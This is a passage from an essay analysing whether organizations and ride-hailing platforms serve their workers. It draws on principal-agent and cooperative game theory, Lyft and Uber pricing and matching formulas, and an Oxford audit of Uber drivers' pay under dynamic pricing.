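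The distinction between a weight and a constraint is close to Immanuel Kant's distinction between treating people as ends and treating them merely as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* quotes a rough definition by Derek Parfit, on which we use people merely as means if we regard them as tools, ignore their well-being and moral claims, and would treat them in whatever way best achieved our aims. In Parfit's example, a gangster sees a barista this way but pays for his coffee because that is the easiest way to get it. The barista should worry about what he would do if paying stopped being the easiest way, but he doesn't seem to wrong her by buying the coffee. By the same reasoning, a company can fail to serve its workers without wronging them.

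### The butcher and the baker

One argument is that weights don't matter as long as people get what they need. Adam Smith gave the classic version in *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that we rely on the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker for our dinner, not on their benevolence. A person in a civilized society needs help from a great many people but hardly has time in a lifetime to befriend a few. There is therefore too little concern for others to feed a city, but exchange can feed it even if no one has that concern.

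Parfit's moral philosophy gives some support to the idea that a system can serve people without caring about them. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013) discusses his example of an egoist who saves someone's life only to get a reward. The egoist deserves no praise but does nothing wrong, and the other person's life is saved whatever the motive. Likewise, a driver who earns a good living may not mind whether the company cares about its drivers.

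Smith is right that self-interested exchange can serve people well in the everyday sense, but this is partly because his diner can go to another butcher. Similar competition protects workers by improving their outside option. In the example above, a rival could adopt policy B, give up one unit of profit, and hire away everyone who works under policy A. The first company would then have to match it. This constraint has the same effect as giving weight to workers' welfare in the company's objective, even if no manager cares about them.

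For this to happen, several employers must want the same workers and must not collude. The workers must know what the jobs are like and be able to afford to leave. Later in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations*, Smith doubted that these conditions usually hold for labor. He thought that employers always and everywhere tacitly combined to keep wages from rising, and the law of his time banned workers, but not employers, from combining. Most employers could live for a year or two without employing anyone, while many workers could not last a week without work. In the long run each side may need the other equally, he wrote, but for the employer "the necessity is not so immediate".

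He also wrote that when demand for labor keeps growing, employers run short of workers and bid against one another, and their combination breaks down. He used this to explain why common laborers earned more in New York than in London, although England was the richer country. In his account, growing wealth raised wages, and he expected them to be low in a rich country that had stopped growing. So the protection that workers get from competition depends on the state of the market, and they can lose it even if no one at their company thinks any differently of them.

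The Ethiopian trial suggests that competition can fail to protect workers even in a market that works fairly well. Blattman calls the labor market relatively frictionless and competitive, and dissatisfied workers did quit. But according to Blattman and colleagues, most applicants had only a vague idea of the work, and they often learned the wage only when the firm hired them. Health risks are even harder to judge. Blattman notes that someone with a breathing problem a year after quitting can hardly know whether the factory caused it. Employers have little reason to compete by reducing a harm that workers can't see, but a company that gave weight to workers' health would try to reduce it anyway.

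### Sharing the objective and being served

The argument that a system serves its people relied partly on their sharing its objective. But sharing a system's objective is about what a person wants, and being served is about what the system wants, so the two can occur in any combination:

| | The system serves the person | The system does not serve the person |
|---|---|---|
| **The person shares its objective** | Cooperative member | Devoted but harmed worker |
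| **The person does not share its objective** | Indifferent but well-paid worker | Conscript |

Even a cooperative can serve some of its members and not others, because their interests differ. Suppose the members of a taxi cooperative vote for more night shifts, and one of them, who has small children, is outvoted. The cooperative still serves her if it takes the disruption to her family into account, for example by paying extra for nights or letting her swap shifts. If the majority ignores the disruption because it can outvote her, the cooperative serves most of its members but not her, even if she believes in it as much as they do.

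A medical intern who works long hours for low pay can be both devoted to her work and harmed by it. She shares the hospital's goal of helping patients recover. If the hospital exhausts her because that treats more patients per dollar, it is using her devotion to do so. The case is hard because she might choose the same schedule herself and object if the hospital spent money on her rest instead of on a scanner. But her willingness to sacrifice her interests doesn't mean that the hospital gives them weight. Content moderators who believe in protecting the public can be in a similar position.

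An accountant at a ride-hailing company may be very well paid and care nothing about transport. Whether she belongs in the table's left-hand column depends on why the company treats her well. If it pays her well only because a rival would otherwise hire her, she benefits without being served. If it also keeps her job open through a long illness, when no rival wants her and nobody outside the company will hear about it, it probably gives her interests some weight.

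The conscript is in the worst position because even the participation constraint gives him little protection. The state will imprison him if he refuses to serve, and almost anything the army does to him may be better than prison. The army will feed him and treat his wounds as far as it needs soldiers who can fight. He may also be a citizen of the country he is defending, and its government may give real weight to his interests in that role even though its army gives them none.

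## Why people take part in systems whose objectives they do not share

Unlike a conscript, a ride-hailing driver takes part willingly and can log off at any time. A theory of organizations from the 1930s explains willing participation without assuming that people share any objective. This casts doubt on the four-premise argument's inference that people who take part in a system willingly must share its objective.

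### Inducements and contributions

The theory that organizations survive by making people willing to stay in them comes from Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company and wrote *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). The economist Herbert Simon developed it further and described Barnard's account in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). Each participant receives inducements, such as pay or prestige, and makes contributions, such as work or money. *Markets, Bureaucracies and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) cites a version by James March and Simon, in which an organization exists as long as the inducements it can offer its members exceed the contributions it asks of them.

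Members make this comparison by their own standards. A driver may prefer $25 to a free hour, while the company prefers an hour of driving to $25. Both gain from the exchange because they want different things.

Barnard counted investors, customers and suppliers as participants, along with employees. Passengers book rides willingly, but that doesn't mean they share the company's goal of gaining market share. Drivers do the work, but their reasons for taking part can have just as little to do with the company's goals.

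Unlike passengers, employees also agree to take orders. Simon described a "zone of indifference or acceptance" within which employees let the employer decide what they do. When an employer hires a secretary, for example, the employer doesn't yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary doesn't much mind which ones they are, so it suits both to settle the wage now and leave the choice of letters for later. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, had earlier modeled when people would rationally prefer such a contract to an ordinary sale, and what limits they would put on the employer's authority.

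Within those limits, the secretary doesn't have to weigh the purpose of each letter. She may type one supporting a merger she would vote against. She would probably refuse to forge a signature, because that lies outside the zone. Typing the merger letter shows only that she didn't object to its purpose enough to refuse, not that she agreed with it.

A driver who sees the fare and destination before accepting a trip is more like a seller than Simon's secretary. But drivers also accept the company's rules about ratings and cancellations, usually without asking what the rules are for.

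In Simon's theory, workers and owners can bargain over the surplus that remains once everyone has enough reason to stay, so the workers' share depends on their bargaining position. Simon contrasted this with the classical theory of the firm, in which the owners get all of the surplus.

### The least a company has to pay

Consider first a company that can make a driver a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This is the simplest form of what economists call the principal-agent problem. The company chooses a task *e* and pay *w* to

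maximize output(*e*) − *w*,

subject to *u*(*w*) − *c*(*e*) ≥ the outside option.

- output(*e*) is the money that the driver's work brings in.
- *w* is what the company pays for it, so output(*e*) − *w* is the company's profit.
- *u*(*w*) is what the pay is worth to the driver.
- *c*(*e*) is what the task costs the driver in time and effort.
- The outside option is measured on the same scale as *u* and *c*.

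The second line is the participation constraint. Output does not appear in it, so the driver can accept the offer without knowing the company's goal, let alone wanting the company to achieve it.

At the company's optimum the constraint binds, meaning that its two sides are equal: *u*(*w*) = *c*(*e*) + the outside option. If an offer left the driver strictly better off than the outside option, the company could lower the pay slightly, and the driver would still accept and do the same work. Profit would rise, so the original offer can't have been the best one for the company.

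Suppose a driver works *e* hours a day, each hour brings in $40, and the driver values each dollar of pay at one dollar. Each further hour is more tiring than the last, so the driver needs 2*e*² dollars to make up for the effort of working *e* hours. The driver's outside option is worth $50. The company then chooses *e* to maximize 40*e* − 2*e*² − 50, which gives ten hours. The table also shows what happens if better software raises the takings to $48 an hour, or if the driver's outside option improves to $80 instead.

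| | Original case | Better software | Better outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Money brought in | $400 | $576 | $400 |
| Driver's pay | $250 | $338 | $280 |
| Company's profit | $150 | $238 | $120 |
| Driver's pay minus cost of effort | $50 | $50 | $80 |

The better software increases the driver's pay by $88, but this exactly offsets the effort of working two extra hours, so all of the gain goes to the company. Only the improvement in the outside option makes the driver better off, and it would do so even if the company were doing badly, as long as the company still wanted the driver.

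### When workers get more than the minimum

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the company can see what the driver does, knows what the work costs the driver, and can set pay as low as it likes. If any of these fails, the driver may end up with more than the outside option.

Suppose the company can't observe effort. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example in which a worker can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or make a high effort at a cost of 2. Doing nothing brings in nothing. Moderate effort brings in 7 half of the time, high effort brings in 7 five times out of six, and either brings in 1 otherwise. The employer sees only the result, so it pays a bonus *t* when the job brings in 7 and nothing in other cases. The worker will choose high effort over moderate effort if

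(5/6)*t* − 2 ≥ (1/2)*t* − 1, or *t* ≥ 3.

The smallest bonus that works is therefore 3. The worker earns 2.5 on average and gives up 2 in effort, which leaves 0.5, compared with 0 from the outside option.

The worker can keep this surplus because of limited liability, a rule that pay can't fall below zero. Without that rule, the employer could charge the worker 0.5 for the right to do the job. High effort would still be the worker's best choice, but the surplus would be gone. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) reports the same pattern in a more complicated model, where the participation constraint binds only without limited liability.

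A floor under pay doesn't always help workers, though. *The Risk-Sharing problem under limited liability constraints in a single-period model* (2020) examines a case where the constraint still binds. The floor protects the worker from the worst losses, but the employer offsets this by paying less at other times, so the worker is no better off on average.

A company may also pay more than the minimum to give workers something to lose. Suppose that slacking saves a worker $10 in effort and that the company catches and fires one slacker in four. The job must then be worth at least $40 more than the outside option, because a one-in-four chance of losing $40 offsets the $10 gain. Economists call this extra pay an efficiency wage. If monitoring software lets the company catch half of slackers, $20 is enough.

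Workers also benefit from what the company doesn't know about them. If one driver would make a trip for $10 and another only for $20, and the company needs both but can't tell them apart, it has to offer $20 to each. The first driver then gets $10 more than he would have accepted. *Buying Opinions* (2022) describes a related case, in which a worker privately sees how the work has turned out and can still walk away. The employer then has to give the worker more than he would get by leaving, unless it settles for the lowest possible effort.

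These surpluses can matter a great deal to the people who receive them. But the companies in these examples pay the surpluses because they lack information or can't charge their workers, and would stop if that changed. So these companies don't serve their workers, even though the workers benefit.

### Indispensable together, replaceable one by one

A driver facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer has little bargaining power, but drivers as a group are indispensable to the system. Cooperative game theory, the study of how groups divide what they can produce together, shows how much being indispensable is worth to them.

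A cooperative game specifies how much each possible group of participants could earn on its own. Its core is the set of ways to divide the total that no group could improve on by breaking away. *A many-to-one job market* (Atay, Núñez and Solymosi, 2024) studies the core of markets where firms with a limited number of jobs hire workers. A ride-hailing platform can be treated as one of those firms.

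Suppose that a platform has three drivers but demand for only two trips, each worth 20, and that each driver can make one trip. All amounts are measured above the drivers' outside options, so a driver who gets 0 does exactly as well as elsewhere. If *v* is what a group can earn, *N* is everyone, and *x*(*S*) is what the members of group *S* receive, then every division in the core satisfies

*x*(*S*) ≤ *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *S*).

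No group can get more than it adds to the total. If it did, the others would get less than they could earn without it, and they would do better to break away.

The platform can serve both trips and earn 40 without any one of the three drivers, so a single driver can get at most 40 − 40 = 0 above the outside option. If a driver asks for even 1 more than the outside option, the platform can give both trips to the other two. This is true of each driver, so the platform keeps all 40. With no drivers, however, the total would be 0, so as a group the three can get at most 40 − 0 = 40.

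If the drivers bargain as one, the platform can no longer replace one with another. There are now two parties who can earn 40 together and nothing apart, so any split between them is stable, including one that gives the drivers everything. Other changes have intermediate effects:

| Situation | Most the drivers can get | Least the platform keeps |
|---|---|---|
| All three bargain separately | 0 each | 40 |
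| Two bargain as a pair | 20 for the pair, 0 for the third | 20 |
| All three bargain as one | 40 between them | 0 |
| One leaves town and the other two bargain separately | 20 each | 0 |

In all of these situations, the system can't run without drivers and the trips are worth the same. But when the platform can replace drivers one by one, they don't get a share of that value just because the system needs them as a group.

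A rival platform helps these drivers only if it makes drivers scarce. If it takes over one of the two trips, three drivers still compete for two trips and get nothing extra. If it adds two trips of its own, there are four trips for three drivers, and a platform with a trip to fill will outbid the other for any driver who is getting less than 20. Every driver then gets the full 20.

Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, model how workers' ability to replace each other affects how they organize. In their model, two groups of workers who can replace each other bargain jointly, while groups whose work is complementary bargain separately, because a group that can stop production alone has less need of allies.

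### How people actually split the money

The core predicts an extreme division of the payoff, which real bargainers seldom quite reach. *Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014) states a general result for games where a group earns either everything or nothing. If at least one player is essential to every successful group, players who aren't essential get nothing in the core. Murnighan and Roth (1980) tested such a game with 250 male students in *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining*.

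In each group, one student owned a right shoe and each of the others owned a left shoe. A pair sold for 100 points, and the students bargained over how to divide them. The core of this game would give the right-shoe owner all 100. Right-shoe owners averaged 62.8 points in groups of three and 87.1 in groups of seven. The left-shoe owners therefore got a share, but it was smaller in the larger groups, where the right-shoe owner had more of them to choose from.

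Students in half of the groups could send written messages, and those in the other half could exchange only offers. The owners of the right shoe averaged 71.4 points with messages and 82.5 without them. In groups of seven without messages, their average reached 99.6 by the tenth round, almost exactly what the core predicts.

In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) let one indispensable player and two others talk freely by chat. Players often appealed to fairness, and equal splits were common. In one version, a player who added nothing to what the group could earn still received about a fifth of the total on average. Unlike in the shoe game, all three players together usually earned more than two could, which made it costly to leave anyone out.

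These results make it doubtful that drivers would get nothing at all above their outside option. But a ride-hailing driver's situation seems closer to that of the seven people who couldn't exchange messages than to that of the three who could. The platform has many drivers to choose from, and they respond to its offers one at a time, often without knowing who the other drivers are.

### Exit and voice

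A company gains when its workers have few alternatives. An employer has market power over workers if it can pay them less without losing all of them. Suppose that ten drivers work for $20 an hour and that an eleventh would join for $21. If the company pays everyone the same, hiring the eleventh driver costs it $31 an hour, which is $21 in pay plus a $1 raise for each of the other ten. If another driver would bring in only $28 an hour, the company will stay with ten drivers at $20.

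Even when there are other jobs, moving to one can be expensive. Suppose a ride-hailing driver has leased a car for the work and built up ratings that other companies ignore. If another job would be worth $60 a day to the driver, but giving up the lease and ratings would cost the equivalent of $15 a day, the company only has to offer $45 to keep the driver. A driver who joined when the job was worth $65 may still stay willingly when it is worth $46, mostly because of the cost of leaving.

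The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organization that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. He later explained that in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* he had assumed people generally lose nothing by leaving, unless they feel loyal, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. For the driver with the leased car, both are hard. Such a driver may keep working and say nothing, which looks to the company much like being content.

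Exit can also weaken voice. If the angriest drivers quit, fewer people are left to complain, and the company may be glad to see them go. But their departure can also help the drivers who stay. In the three-driver example, the platform loses no trips when one driver leaves, but it can no longer replace either of the other two.

A company has little reason to listen to a driver who will stay whatever it does. But drivers who can't afford to quit can still press it for changes by logging off together for an evening. They have a stronger reason to do so than drivers who could leave, because they can't escape a pay cut by changing jobs. It is hard to get enough of them to join in, since each driver would benefit from a successful protest without taking part, and a driver who keeps working that evening may earn more than usual. Unions are one way to deal with this problem.

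### People who do share the objective

In these models, people care only about their pay and the effort their work takes, but many real people also care about what their organization achieves. Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, criticized economists for explaining organizations only with ideas such as agency and opportunism. He thought this left out authority, coordination and identification (adopting the organization's aims and successes as one's own).

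Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, put identification into the principal-agent model. Their main example is West Point, the American military academy. On the first day, new cadets have their hair cut off, put on uniforms, and repeat a salute and a set sentence until they get both exactly right. Over four years, the academy tries to give them the same goals as the army. Akerlof and Kranton write a worker's utility as

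*U* = ln *y* − *e* + *I* − *t*|*e*\* − *e*|,

where *y* is income, *e* is effort, and *I* is what the worker gains from thinking of themselves as a certain kind of person, such as an officer. That kind of person has an ideal level of effort, *e*\*, and *t* measures how bad the worker feels about falling short of it or exceeding it. For people who identify with the organization, the ideal is high effort. For outsiders, it is to do as little as possible.

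People who identify with the organization need less of a bonus to work hard, and in this model they will also accept lower pay overall. Suppose the driver in the original case comes to believe in the company's mission and gets satisfaction worth $30 a day from contributing to it. The company can now cut the driver's pay from $250 to $220. The driver's pay and satisfaction, minus the cost of effort, still come to $50, and the company's profit rises by $30. The driver shares the company's objective, but the company gets all the benefit. If several companies competed for committed drivers, the drivers might keep some of it.

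Akerlof and Kranton conclude that a company can profit by spending money to make its workers identify with it, especially where their effort is hard to observe. They expect this to be common in armies, where recruits have often chosen to join, live in isolation and find it hard to quit. A writer who followed West Point cadets for four years reported that many could not afford any other college. A lack of good alternatives can therefore help lead people to share an organization's objectives. Identification is also easy to create. In experiments that began with the psychologist Henri Tajfel, people favored members of their own group even when they knew that the groups were random. So the fact that people have adopted an organization's aims is weak evidence that those aims are good for them.

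Some people share an organization's mission before they join, and organizations may do better by hiring them. Suppose a doctor turns down a better-paid job to work for a medical charity. That sacrifice is evidence that the doctor shares the charity's mission, and we would look for the same kind of evidence in deciding what a system's objective is. It isn't conclusive, because the doctor might simply like the colleagues or the town, but it is much better evidence than a willingness to work for the going rate.

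Some people do share the objectives of the system they take part in, though their willingness to take part doesn't prove it. Their commitment can do a lot of good, because they are more likely to work well when nobody is watching and, Hirschman thought, to stay and complain when others leave. But the organization may still give their interests no weight, as with the hospital and its devoted intern.

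Sometimes people share an organization's aims only in general terms. In the 1930s, Simon studied public playgrounds in Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The agencies' heads seemed to agree on the program's objectives, but they kept fighting over how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising play. The public works administrator saw a playground as a patch of green in a gray city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play with adult help and guidance. Simon called this subgoal identification and thought it arose wherever an organization's overall goal was too vague to guide particular decisions.

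## Gig workers: whether willing participation shows that the system serves you

If willing participation showed that a system serves the people in it, ride-hailing drivers should be among the clearest examples, because they choose when to work and can turn down trips. They are also easier to study than most workers, because ride-hailing companies have published some of their formulas and drivers in Britain have used data-protection law to obtain their own records.

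### Who knows what during a trip

Algorithmic management is software that assigns, prices, monitors or evaluates work, wholly or partly in place of a human manager. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, gives five typical features: continuous monitoring, ongoing assessment, automatic decisions, dealing with a system instead of a person, and low transparency. The last of these matters most here, because accepting an offer means less if you can't see much of what you are accepting. For an Uber driver in Britain, a trip now looks roughly like this:

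| Step | What the company knows | What the driver knows |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | All the waiting passengers and available drivers nearby | The trip on the screen |
| Passenger's fare | The fare and how the software set it | Nothing, unless the passenger mentions it |
| Driver's pay | The pay, the company's cut, and what the driver has accepted before | The pay, and the company's average cut over the week |
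| Acceptance | Every past answer, and what the software does with it | Their own answers |
| Rating | Which passenger gave which score | An average score |
| Deactivation | What triggered it | That the account is blocked, but not always why |

Uber fares used to depend on a trip's time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed 20%, later 25%, so a driver's pay was easy to connect to the passenger's fare. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. According to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the fare and the pay now vary independently, depending on the location, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors Uber does not disclose. Uber also bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Passengers know their own fare but can't tell whether it is typical. Consumer Reports'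 *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and its American rival Lyft give different customers very different prices for the same rides.

Drivers can also be unsure whether refusing a trip counts against them. One driver told the British researchers that after refusing two trips they got no offers, wondered whether the system was ignoring them, and felt they had better accept the next trip whether or not it suited them. According to *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019), Uber lets drivers refuse trips without a penalty. But drivers who can't check this may act as if there were a penalty, so a long record of accepted trips may partly reflect caution.

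The last step in the table has been the most controversial. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for letting software block drivers' accounts with no human involved. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that received the original complaint, says that Uber blocked accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) says this happened between 2018 and 2022. Gilbert's *Uber hit with €825m fine by Dutch data protection authority* (2026) reports that Uber will appeal, saying the fine is disproportionate and concerns historic practices.

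### Driver income in the companies' formulas

Some of what the software optimizes is public. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe the matching algorithm that Lyft introduced in 2021. Every few seconds, it gathers the waiting riders and available drivers and chooses matches to

maximize the sum of *w*(*i*, *j*) × *a*(*i*, *j*),

where *a*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if rider *i* gets driver *j* and 0 otherwise, and nobody can have more than one match. The weight *w* measures how good a match is:

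*w* = *r* + (1 − *p*) × (*γ*ᵈ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)).

- *r* is the money expected from the trip.
- *p* is the probability that someone cancels.
- *V*(*s*) is what an average driver at this place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours, and *V*(*s*′) is the same for the destination.
- *γ*ᵈ discounts later earnings according to the length of the trip, *d*.

In the engineers' example, a driver who logs on in Oakland at 7 a.m. can expect to earn $225. If nobody cancels, a $45 trip that ends where the driver can expect to earn another $200 has a weight of $45 + $200 − $225 = $20. A $30 trip that ends where the driver can expect another $220 has a weight of $25, so the software would rank it higher.

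The paper describes *r* sometimes as the driver's earnings and sometimes as the fare, so the system's objective may not consist entirely of driver income, even though it appears to. The two are interchangeable when the driver gets a fixed share of the fare, because the matches that earn drivers the most then also earn the company the most. When the share varies, they can lead to different matches. Suppose one trip has a fare of $40 and pays the driver $24, while an otherwise identical one has a fare of $36 and pays $27. A formula based on fares favors the first, and one based on pay favors the second. As long as both goals lead to the same matches, we can't tell from the formula which one Lyft would give up for the other.

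The formula also adds up earnings across drivers, so the total is the same whichever driver gets the money. Lyft tested the formula by switching it on and off at different hours in most of its markets. The share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and Lyft estimated a revenue gain of more than $30 million a year. Azagirre and colleagues say that drivers gained too, which is plausible, but their table of results doesn't include driver pay.

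*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a similar dispatcher at the Chinese company DiDi raised total driver income by over 1.3%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the result came from a two-week test in five cities. The gains were concentrated in the larger cities, and results in the smallest markets were flat or slightly worse. This is decent evidence that better dispatching can benefit drivers as a group, though the gain is small. It does little to show that DiDi serves them, because a company that cared only about completing more trips would want the same software.

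Uber's published formulas give driver income a smaller role. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning*, describe how the company divides its budget between cities and between "levers" such as driver bonuses and rider promotions. If *b* is the budget for one lever in one city and week, the system chooses the budgets to

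maximize the sum of *obj*(*b*) over cities and weeks,

subject to a total budget *B* and a floor and ceiling for each *b*. The paper doesn't disclose *obj*, calling it only "some objective of importance to the business", but it names gross bookings and net income as two of the company's important metrics. Drivers' bonuses appear in this formula as spending. A city's drivers get a larger bonus if it would raise *obj* by more than spending the money elsewhere. Driver income could be part of *obj* too, but nothing in the paper suggests that it is.

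Garg and Nazerzadeh's paper deals with drivers' pay itself. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber, and the paper presents the theory behind the way Uber pays drivers extra at busy times. The company sets fares to maximize an objective such as profit or welfare, and it sets pay separately, subject to

max *R*(*w*, *σ*) ≥ *R*₀.

Here *w* is the pay for each kind of trip, *σ* is the driver's policy about which trips to accept, *R*(*w*, *σ*) is what the driver earns per hour as a result, and *R*₀ is what the driver could earn elsewhere. This is a participation constraint, and driver income does not appear in the objective unless the company chooses to maximize welfare. A second constraint, based on Uber's practice at the time, requires the company to roughly pass on to drivers what riders pay in busy and quiet periods. Under that rule, drivers could earn well above *R*₀, but only for as long as the company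 kept it.

The pay also has to be set so that drivers earn the most by accepting every trip. Uber used to multiply pay at busy times, for example by 1.6, which added $6 to a $10 trip and $24 to a $40 trip. A driver who expected the busy period to end soon could gain by refusing short trips and waiting for a long one. Uber switched to adding a flat amount, such as $7.80, to each trip, which makes short trips relatively more attractive. This may well have been fairer to drivers who took whatever trips they were offered. But when a company has designed its pay so that drivers will accept every trip, their willingness to do so shows that the design works, but it shows little about whether the company cares how they fare.

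### The Oxford audit

The best evidence on what has happened to drivers under dynamic pricing is a study by Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford. In Britain, people can ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. With help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, 258 Uber drivers requested their data and shared it with the researchers. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Because it came from Uber's own systems, it included fares that the app hides from drivers.

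The researchers measured hourly pay in two ways. The first counts only the time that Uber treats as work and pays for, from when a driver sets off to collect a passenger until the trip ends. The second also counts the time drivers spend logged in and waiting for an offer, as an employment tribunal did in a ruling that the UK Supreme Court backed in 2021.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
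| Hourly pay, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Mean driver share of the fare | 75% | 75% |
| Median driver share of the fare | 75% | 71% |
| Uber's surplus per driver hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but not for the cost of fuel, insurance or maintenance.

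Hourly pay fell by 14% when waiting time is counted but by only 3% when it is not, so most of the fall came from drivers spending more of their time unpaid. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that the paid share of drivers' logged-in time fell from about 60% to about 53%. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for their next job than they spent with passengers.

The averages include drivers who joined or left during the two years, so the researchers also looked at 114 who worked throughout. After the change, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, which makes sense only if these two figures, unlike those in the table, are not adjusted for inflation. If so, these drivers' real losses were larger than the figures show.

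Pay also became harder to predict. A statistical model the researchers trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well, but one trained on 2022 trips did far worse on 2023 than guessing the average. But models trained on 2016 or 2017 did reasonably well on 2023, so part of that failure may be a quirk of the data or the method. A model trained on 2023 predicted 2024 well, which suggests that experienced drivers could learn the new patterns in time.

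Binns and colleagues caution that their 258 drivers are a small part of the roughly 100,000 in the UK, and that people who sign up with an organization like Worker Info Exchange may be more likely to have had trouble with Uber. The study also can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and the way they worked may all have changed at the same time. This matters most for waiting, because drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many new people, which would lengthen waits under any pricing system.

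### How a stable average can hide a larger cut

When the press reported that Uber sometimes took nearly half of a fare, a spokesman replied that this was not the case when averaged over the week, and that the company's cut had been stable for years. The audit partly supports Uber, since the mean driver share stayed at 75%. But drivers can lose money even when the mean doesn't change. Consider five trips under the new system:

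| Fare | Driver's share | Driver gets | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | 65% | £19.50 | £10.50 |
| £25 | 68% | £17.00 | £8.00 |
| £20 | 71% | £14.20 | £5.80 |
| £15 | 71% | £10.65 | £4.35 |
| £10 | 100% | £10.00 | £0.00 |
| **£100** | **Mean 75%, median 71%** | **£71.35** | **£28.65** |

The mean share is 75%, the same as under the old fixed split, but the company now keeps £28.65 of every £100 instead of £25. One trip with a high driver's share raises the mean, but its fare is low, so it adds little to total pay. The audit found the same pattern in the real data. Uber took a larger percentage of higher fares, while on some other trips the driver received more than the passenger had paid. Only 46% of drivers still averaged at least 75%.

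The researchers use this pattern to explain a 38% rise in Uber's surplus per hour on trips, where surplus means what Uber keeps from fares after paying the driver. That figure needs more caution than the others. It compares January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, with March 2023 to October 2024, and the data on shares has a gap of about a year between the two periods. The researchers don't say they adjusted the surplus for inflation, and British prices rose a lot over that time. The surplus also isn't profit, because Uber pays other costs out of it.

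Even so, the change is evidence about whether Uber serves its drivers. Under a fixed percentage, Uber could not raise a fare without raising the driver's pay. It replaced that rule with one that lets it keep more of the fare on an expensive trip, and it stopped showing drivers the fare. One could defend varying the pay because, on the trips where Uber loses money, some passengers might not have found a driver without the extra pay. That defense doesn't explain why drivers shouldn't see the fare.

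Most of the 114 drivers were worse off than a year earlier, but they kept driving. They may have had no better alternative. One driver at the researchers' workshop said they had all agreed to dynamic pricing because they had no other option. Continuing to work under the new terms shows that the drivers still preferred those terms to their alternatives, and the same would be true if their pay had fallen half as much or somewhat more.

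### What flexible hours are worth

The strongest evidence on the other side concerns the value of flexible hours, which hourly pay leaves out. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) estimates Uber drivers' reservation wages, the lowest pay they would accept to work in a given hour, from data on their hours and earnings. These wages change through the week. A parent may be happy to drive for $10 an hour while the children are at school but want $28 at dinner time.

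Suppose the lowest pay a driver would accept (the reservation wage) is $10, $15 and $28 for each of three hours, and the job pays $20 an hour. A driver who can choose hours will work the first two and earn $15 (10 + 5) more than the least they would have accepted. A driver who has to work all three or none will gain only $7 (10 + 5 − 8). Flexibility more than doubles the benefit, although the hourly pay is the same.

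Chen and colleagues estimated that Uber drivers get more than twice the surplus they would get from less flexible arrangements. They also estimated that drivers would cut their hours by more than two thirds if they had to work inflexible hours for the same pay. One of the four authors, Emily Oehlsen, worked at Uber, and the company provided the data through her. Uber also had the right to review the paper, though the authors say this was only to check that it didn't represent confidential information misleadingly. These ties call for some caution, but the basic finding is easy to believe because people with children or second jobs often say they drive for the flexible hours.

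Many drivers therefore probably benefit from Uber more than the Oxford figures on hourly pay suggest. The two studies are compatible, since a driver can value flexibility highly and still have lost £3 an hour. The Oxford study compares flexible work at two different times, while the other compares flexible with inflexible work at the same pay, using data from before dynamic pricing.

Flexibility is also weaker evidence that Uber serves drivers than that they benefit, because it costs Uber little. An extra driver who logs on and waits adds almost nothing to the company's costs and helps passengers get a car quickly. Each driver is also easier to replace when there are more drivers than trips, as in the example of three drivers and two trips. If Uber had to pay for waiting time, the same freedom would be expensive to offer, and whether Uber kept offering it would be much better evidence of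 whether it serves drivers.

Some of the drivers' waiting may result from their flexible hours. Binns and colleagues suggest that a company with Uber's data could forecast demand and let drivers work hours arranged in advance, which would reduce waiting. It would also take away some of the freedom that drivers value. A driver at the workshop proposed a milder change, in which Uber would advise drivers on which hours to work. Drivers could ignore the advice, so a company that gave even a little weight to their time would have reason to try this, unless it expected the advice to leave passengers without cars.

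### Paying each driver the least they would accept

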